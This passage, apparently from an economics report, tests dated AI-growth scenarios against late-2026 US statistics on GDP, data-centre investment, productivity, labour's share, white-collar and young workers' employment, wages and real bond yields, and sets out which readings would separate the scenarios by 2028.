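A national fund that bought shares in foreign AI companies would avoid that problem, but the countries that need one most have the least to invest. Their alternative is a share of the taxes collected in other countries. Trammell and Patel consider such sharing even less likely than a worldwide capital tax, because a country that attracted most of the world's capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and ignore any threat of sanctions.

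## Checking the scenarios against current data

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by December 2026 there are four years of official statistics to compare with the forecasts. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios are the easiest to test because they come with dates. Their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios have US growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent in 2030. A statistic can help to choose between them only if they already predict different values for it and nothing else would produce the same value, and few widely reported figures meet both conditions.

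### Growth and the building of data centres

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The government's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.4 percent. A further estimate is due on 23 December (EconoTimes, *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%*, 2026).

An annual rate is what growth would be if one quarter's pace continued for a year. Quarters vary a lot, and the rate went from 0.2 percent at the end of 2025 to 2.2 percent in the spring of 2026. The change over a full year is a better guide. By that measure, the output of businesses outside farming rose 2.6 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

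Part of the 4.3 percent growth came from building data centres. According to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese news agency report, business investment grew at a rate of 16.1 percent. Equipment contributed 8.2 points of that, software about 3.4 and buildings 1.8. Business investment is roughly a seventh of US GDP, so these three added about 1.9 points to GDP growth (13.4/7). AI investment contributed at most that much, since the total also includes aircraft, factories and ordinary office software.

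The net contribution was smaller because the United States imports much of the equipment. A $1 million server from abroad adds $1 million to investment and subtracts $1 million as an import, which leaves GDP unchanged. Net imports of large computers reached $450 billion a year in 2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). Imports of all kinds took about 2.6 points off growth in the third quarter. Competition from data centres also reduced housing investment, which fell at a rate of 3.3 percent in the first estimate, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

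A boom in data centre construction is compatible with all three scenarios. Companies build data centres because they expect AI to be valuable, and that expectation could be wrong. The scenarios differ in how much work AI takes over once the data centres are running.

### Productivity

Output per hour of work is closer to what the scenarios describe. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised the estimate to 2.4 percent on 8 December. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent. That does not necessarily mark a break with the past, because the Bureau first reported the same rate for the third quarter of 2025, and the rate for the next quarter was 1.6 percent, according to Quartz (2026).

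Averages over several years are more informative:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a poor decade to about its long-run average. AI can explain only a small part of the recovery if Korinek and colleagues are right that it was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. The larger of their two estimates of the gain from each use implies that AI raised TFP by about 0.4 percent (0.6 × 0.014 × 0.45). Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared, and allowing for extra investment, that adds a little under 0.2 points a year to growth in output per worker. Growth has risen by 0.8 points from the previous period, and some of that rise came before ChatGPT. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm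 EY-Parthenon, attributes the recovery to a decade of older automation, restraint in hiring and capital spending, as Roytburg reports.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a larger gain for companies outside finance, where output per hour rose 5.0 percent over the year. Statisticians build that measure from companies' incomes, and profits per unit of output rose 18.7 percent, so some of the gain may reflect unusually high profits rather than workers getting more done. In manufacturing, output per hour fell slightly.

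### Labour's share of income

Employees received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on track to be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' broader measure, which includes the self-employed, shows when most of the fall in labor's share happened.

| Date | Labour share, Bureau's measure |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
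| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2010 to 2025 | mostly 54% to 57% |
| Late 2025 | 53.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the 1960 figure and the range since 2010, and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the 2000 figure. Workers' share of national income has fallen 11.2 percentage points since 2000. It had already fallen to between 54 and 57 percent more than a decade before ChatGPT, so between 60 and 90 percent of the fall predates modern AI. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

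The share recently fell 1.1 points in three quarters, faster than the average pace in the substantial scenario, in which it falls 3.9 points by 2030. But AI is involved in 1.4 percent of work, so it cannot have caused this drop by replacing people. If the effect grows in proportion to AI's share of work, the substantial scenario implies a fall of less than half a point so far (3.9 × 1.4/12).

Inflation and profits are more likely explanations for the fall in labour's share. Hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Daco attributes the weak real pay to higher oil prices and expects large companies to capture most of the early gains from AI. Companies that sell chips and computing can profit heavily from the AI building boom before AI replaces any workers, so AI may be lowering labour's share in a way the scenarios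 leave out. If so, the effect could fade when the boom ends.

### Missing white-collar jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had followed its 2005–19 path, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which study the labour market (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers are holding back on hiring rather than laying people off.

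The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million given by a trend line that runs seven years past its last data point. A slowdown in white-collar growth of about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019, for any reason, would account for the whole gap (ln(33.4/31.9)/7 = 0.0066). The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on the trend and is harder to dismiss, though April 2023 was close to the end of that hiring boom.

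The report's white-collar group is also much narrower than the cognitive occupations in Korinek and colleagues' model, which employ about 100 million people. The 1.5 million missing jobs are 1.5 percent of that total. In the substantial scenario, 3.9 percent of cognitive jobs disappear by 2030, and in the extreme scenario, 21.5 percent do.

Nevertheless, all the scenarios would begin with weak hiring and few layoffs, because firms in the model leave posts empty before they dismiss anyone. Layoffs were rare in late 2026. International Business Times reported in December that weekly claims for unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest level in decades.

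### Young workers in exposed occupations

If employers are hiring less, young people should be affected first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then compared employment in the most and least exposed ones within the same firm and month. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as a fall in sales.

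Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed. In a November 2025 version of the analysis, with more months of data, the relative fall was 16 percent. The number of software developers of that age dropped nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay changed little. The losses occurred where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, not where they use it for help.

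Critics object mainly to the timing. The fall began soon after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had reorganised work around it. Interest rates were also rising, and technology companies were cutting back. Comparing jobs within a firm doesn't fully answer this objection, since a company that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 would later cut them and keep its receptionists. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and computing occupations, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

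The effect is also small for the economy as a whole. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of jobs. If a fifth of those jobs are highly exposed, a 13 percent fall in the exposed jobs lowers total employment by about 0.2 percent, too little to show in the unemployment rate.

Later evidence from the United States points the same way. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that links college subjects to jobs and pay, found that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went to work in lower-paying industries. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks this strengthens the case that AI played a role, but that the correction in technology hiring is still part of the explanation. The Burning Glass report found that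 the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, and about average elsewhere.

### Pay and hours across whole occupations

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. Because some employers encouraged chatbot use and others didn't, the researchers could compare otherwise similar workers before and after the tools arrived.

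Earnings and hours did not change measurably in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. A later version, which follows people for two years, rules out effects above 2 percent. Workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time, and only 3 to 7 percent of that gain reached their pay. The resulting average pay rise, at most 0.2 percent (0.03 × 0.07), would be too small to detect even in these records.

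The Danish and American results are compatible, because a large fall in hiring of the youngest workers can be hidden in an average over everyone in an occupation. The Danish surveys also ended before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. They are strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay by 2024, but not that the AI of 2026 has little effect.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion from Brynjolfsson and his co-authors. They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, drawing on records of how people use Claude. They found no effect on employment, but "a 6.7% decline in real wage growth" in highly exposed occupations after 2023. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary, so the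 figure probably means that pay was 6.7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

The details make AI an unlikely sole cause. Service workers lost 24.3 percent and the lowest-paid quarter 10.7 percent, while top earners, many of whom use AI heavily, had no measurable loss. Pay in low-wage jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic and then slowed, which could produce the same pattern. These studies do not settle whether pay or employment adjusts first, which matters a great deal in Korinek and colleagues' model.

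### What interest rates imply

Bond prices offer a way to measure expectations about years for which no statistics exist yet. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish developed the test in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. It starts from a standard equation for the interest rate after inflation:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here g is expected growth in consumption and, as in Moll and colleagues' model, ρ is impatience and γ is the preference for steady spending. Faster expected growth raises the interest rate. Fear that AI will kill everyone also raises it, through a higher ρ, because people who expect that have little reason to save. Long-term rates should therefore be high if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. Chow and his co-authors found that real rates have tended to be higher before periods of faster growth. Because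 rates were low when they wrote in 2023, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

The test is good at rejecting near-certainty and poor at rejecting moderate probabilities. Suppose investors think that growth might rise from 2 to 10 percent a year after ten years and stay there for twenty more. With γ at 1, the yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end would rise as follows:

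| Probability of fast growth | Added to the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 1.7 points |
| 100% | 5.3 points |

A 20 percent chance adds much less than a fifth of 5.3 points, because investors value money most if growth disappoints, and the bond's price mainly reflects that case.

The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about 1.5 percent in early 2023 to about 2.5 percent in 2025. If expectations about AI explained the entire rise, the implied probability of the fast-growth path would be roughly one in three. Government borrowing is an obvious alternative explanation, since US federal debt is about $40 trillion. Companies building data centres also compete for savings, which can raise rates whether or not their investments pay off.

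Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi separated AI from these other influences in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by examining bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard equation, that means investors lowered their growth expectations or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. These declines are hard to reconcile with the claim that news about AI drove the rise in yields.

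Anyone repeating the test should use inflation-protected bonds, because yields on ordinary bonds also rise with expected inflation. US consumer prices were 3.8 percent higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to Brown.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus asked what the national accounts would look like if computing were gradually replacing other inputs and growth were about to accelerate without limit. Such acceleration requires an elasticity of substitution above 1 between computing and other inputs. Productivity growth would then keep rising, capital would take a growing share of income, and computing would make up a growing share of the capital stock.

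Nordhaus found that most of these signs were missing. Capital's share and computing's share of the capital stock were rising, but so slowly that he expected a singularity by this route to be many decades away at least. Several of the tests can be brought up to date:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | Back to its average since 1947 |
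| Capital's share keeps rising | At a record, but most of the rise predates AI |
| Real wages grow faster and faster | Up 0.7 percent in a year |
| Firms shift investment towards computing | Investment in computers growing 37.4 percent a year, in software 9.6 percent |

The last sign has changed most. Both rates, from the first estimate for the third quarter, are well above the growth rate of the economy. This counts as a pass only if firms are spending more on computing because it is cheap and replaces other inputs, as Nordhaus's mechanism requires. A race to build data centres before competitors do would raise the same figures for a few years. The way to distinguish the two is to see whether computing's share of income stays high after the building slows down, which it did not do after the dot-com boom.

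### Why 2026 is too early to choose a scenario

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and differ in how fast AI's share of work then grows. The table assumes that this share grows at a constant rate to its 2030 value, and that income shares and jobs change in proportion. The paths in the model may differ, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Rough path | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
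|---|---|---|---|
| Work involving AI, end of 2026 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Work involving AI, end of 2027 | 2.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Work involving AI, end of 2028 | 3.0% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| GDP growth during 2028 | 2.3% | 4.1% | about 10% |
| Fall in labour share, mid-2026 to end of 2028 | 0.4 points | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Fall in cognitive jobs over the same period | 0.3% | 1.9% | 8% |

At the end of 2026, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by about 0.6 percent of all work. If each use brings the same gain in both scenarios, that difference is worth about 0.15 percent of output (0.6 × 0.0054 × 0.45). This is smaller than an ordinary data revision. In November, a revision to one quarter's growth, from 3.4 to 4.3 percent a year, raised the estimated level of GDP by about 0.2 percent.

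### Readings that would separate the scenarios by 2028

The scenarios will diverge first in how much work people hand to AI, because everything else in them follows from it. By the end of 2027, that amount would be more than twice as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Korinek and colleagues set the starting value partly by judgement, so its growth is more informative than its level. Surveys that ask the same workers every few months how many hours of their work AI does would measure that growth better than counts of firms that use AI at all.

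GDP data can identify the extreme scenario by the end of 2028, since growth near 10 percent would have no peacetime precedent outside a recovery from a slump. Distinguishing 4.1 percent growth from 2.3 percent is harder. If quarterly growth typically differs from its trend by 2 percentage points, an average over eight quarters still differs by about 0.7 points (2/√8), and an investment boom can lift growth for that long. The comparison becomes much clearer if spending on data centres levels off, because productivity growth that stayed high afterwards would have to come from using AI rather than building it.

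Labour's share has the same limitation. It has fallen about 0.4 points a year since 2000, so a further fall of a point by the end of 2028 could simply continue that trend. On the Bureau's measure, the extreme scenario implies a share of about 47 percent by then, and the substantial scenario about 51 percent. A share below 48 percent would be hard to explain without AI, but 51 percent could result from the existing trend plus a period of high profits.

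Relative pay may be the most useful labour-market figure for checking the scenarios. In the substantial scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations is 5.9 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, and pay inside them is slightly lower. Higher interest rates would not produce that gap, because they hurt builders as well as office workers. A shortage of electricians for data centres could produce it, so the test should include nurses' aides and others whose work is unrelated to the building boom.

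If the correction in technology hiring caused the fall in hiring of young workers, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI should recover as the effects of excess hiring in 2021 and 2022 fade. If AI caused the fall, the losses should continue and spread to workers in their late twenties and thirties as AI takes over tasks that need more experience.
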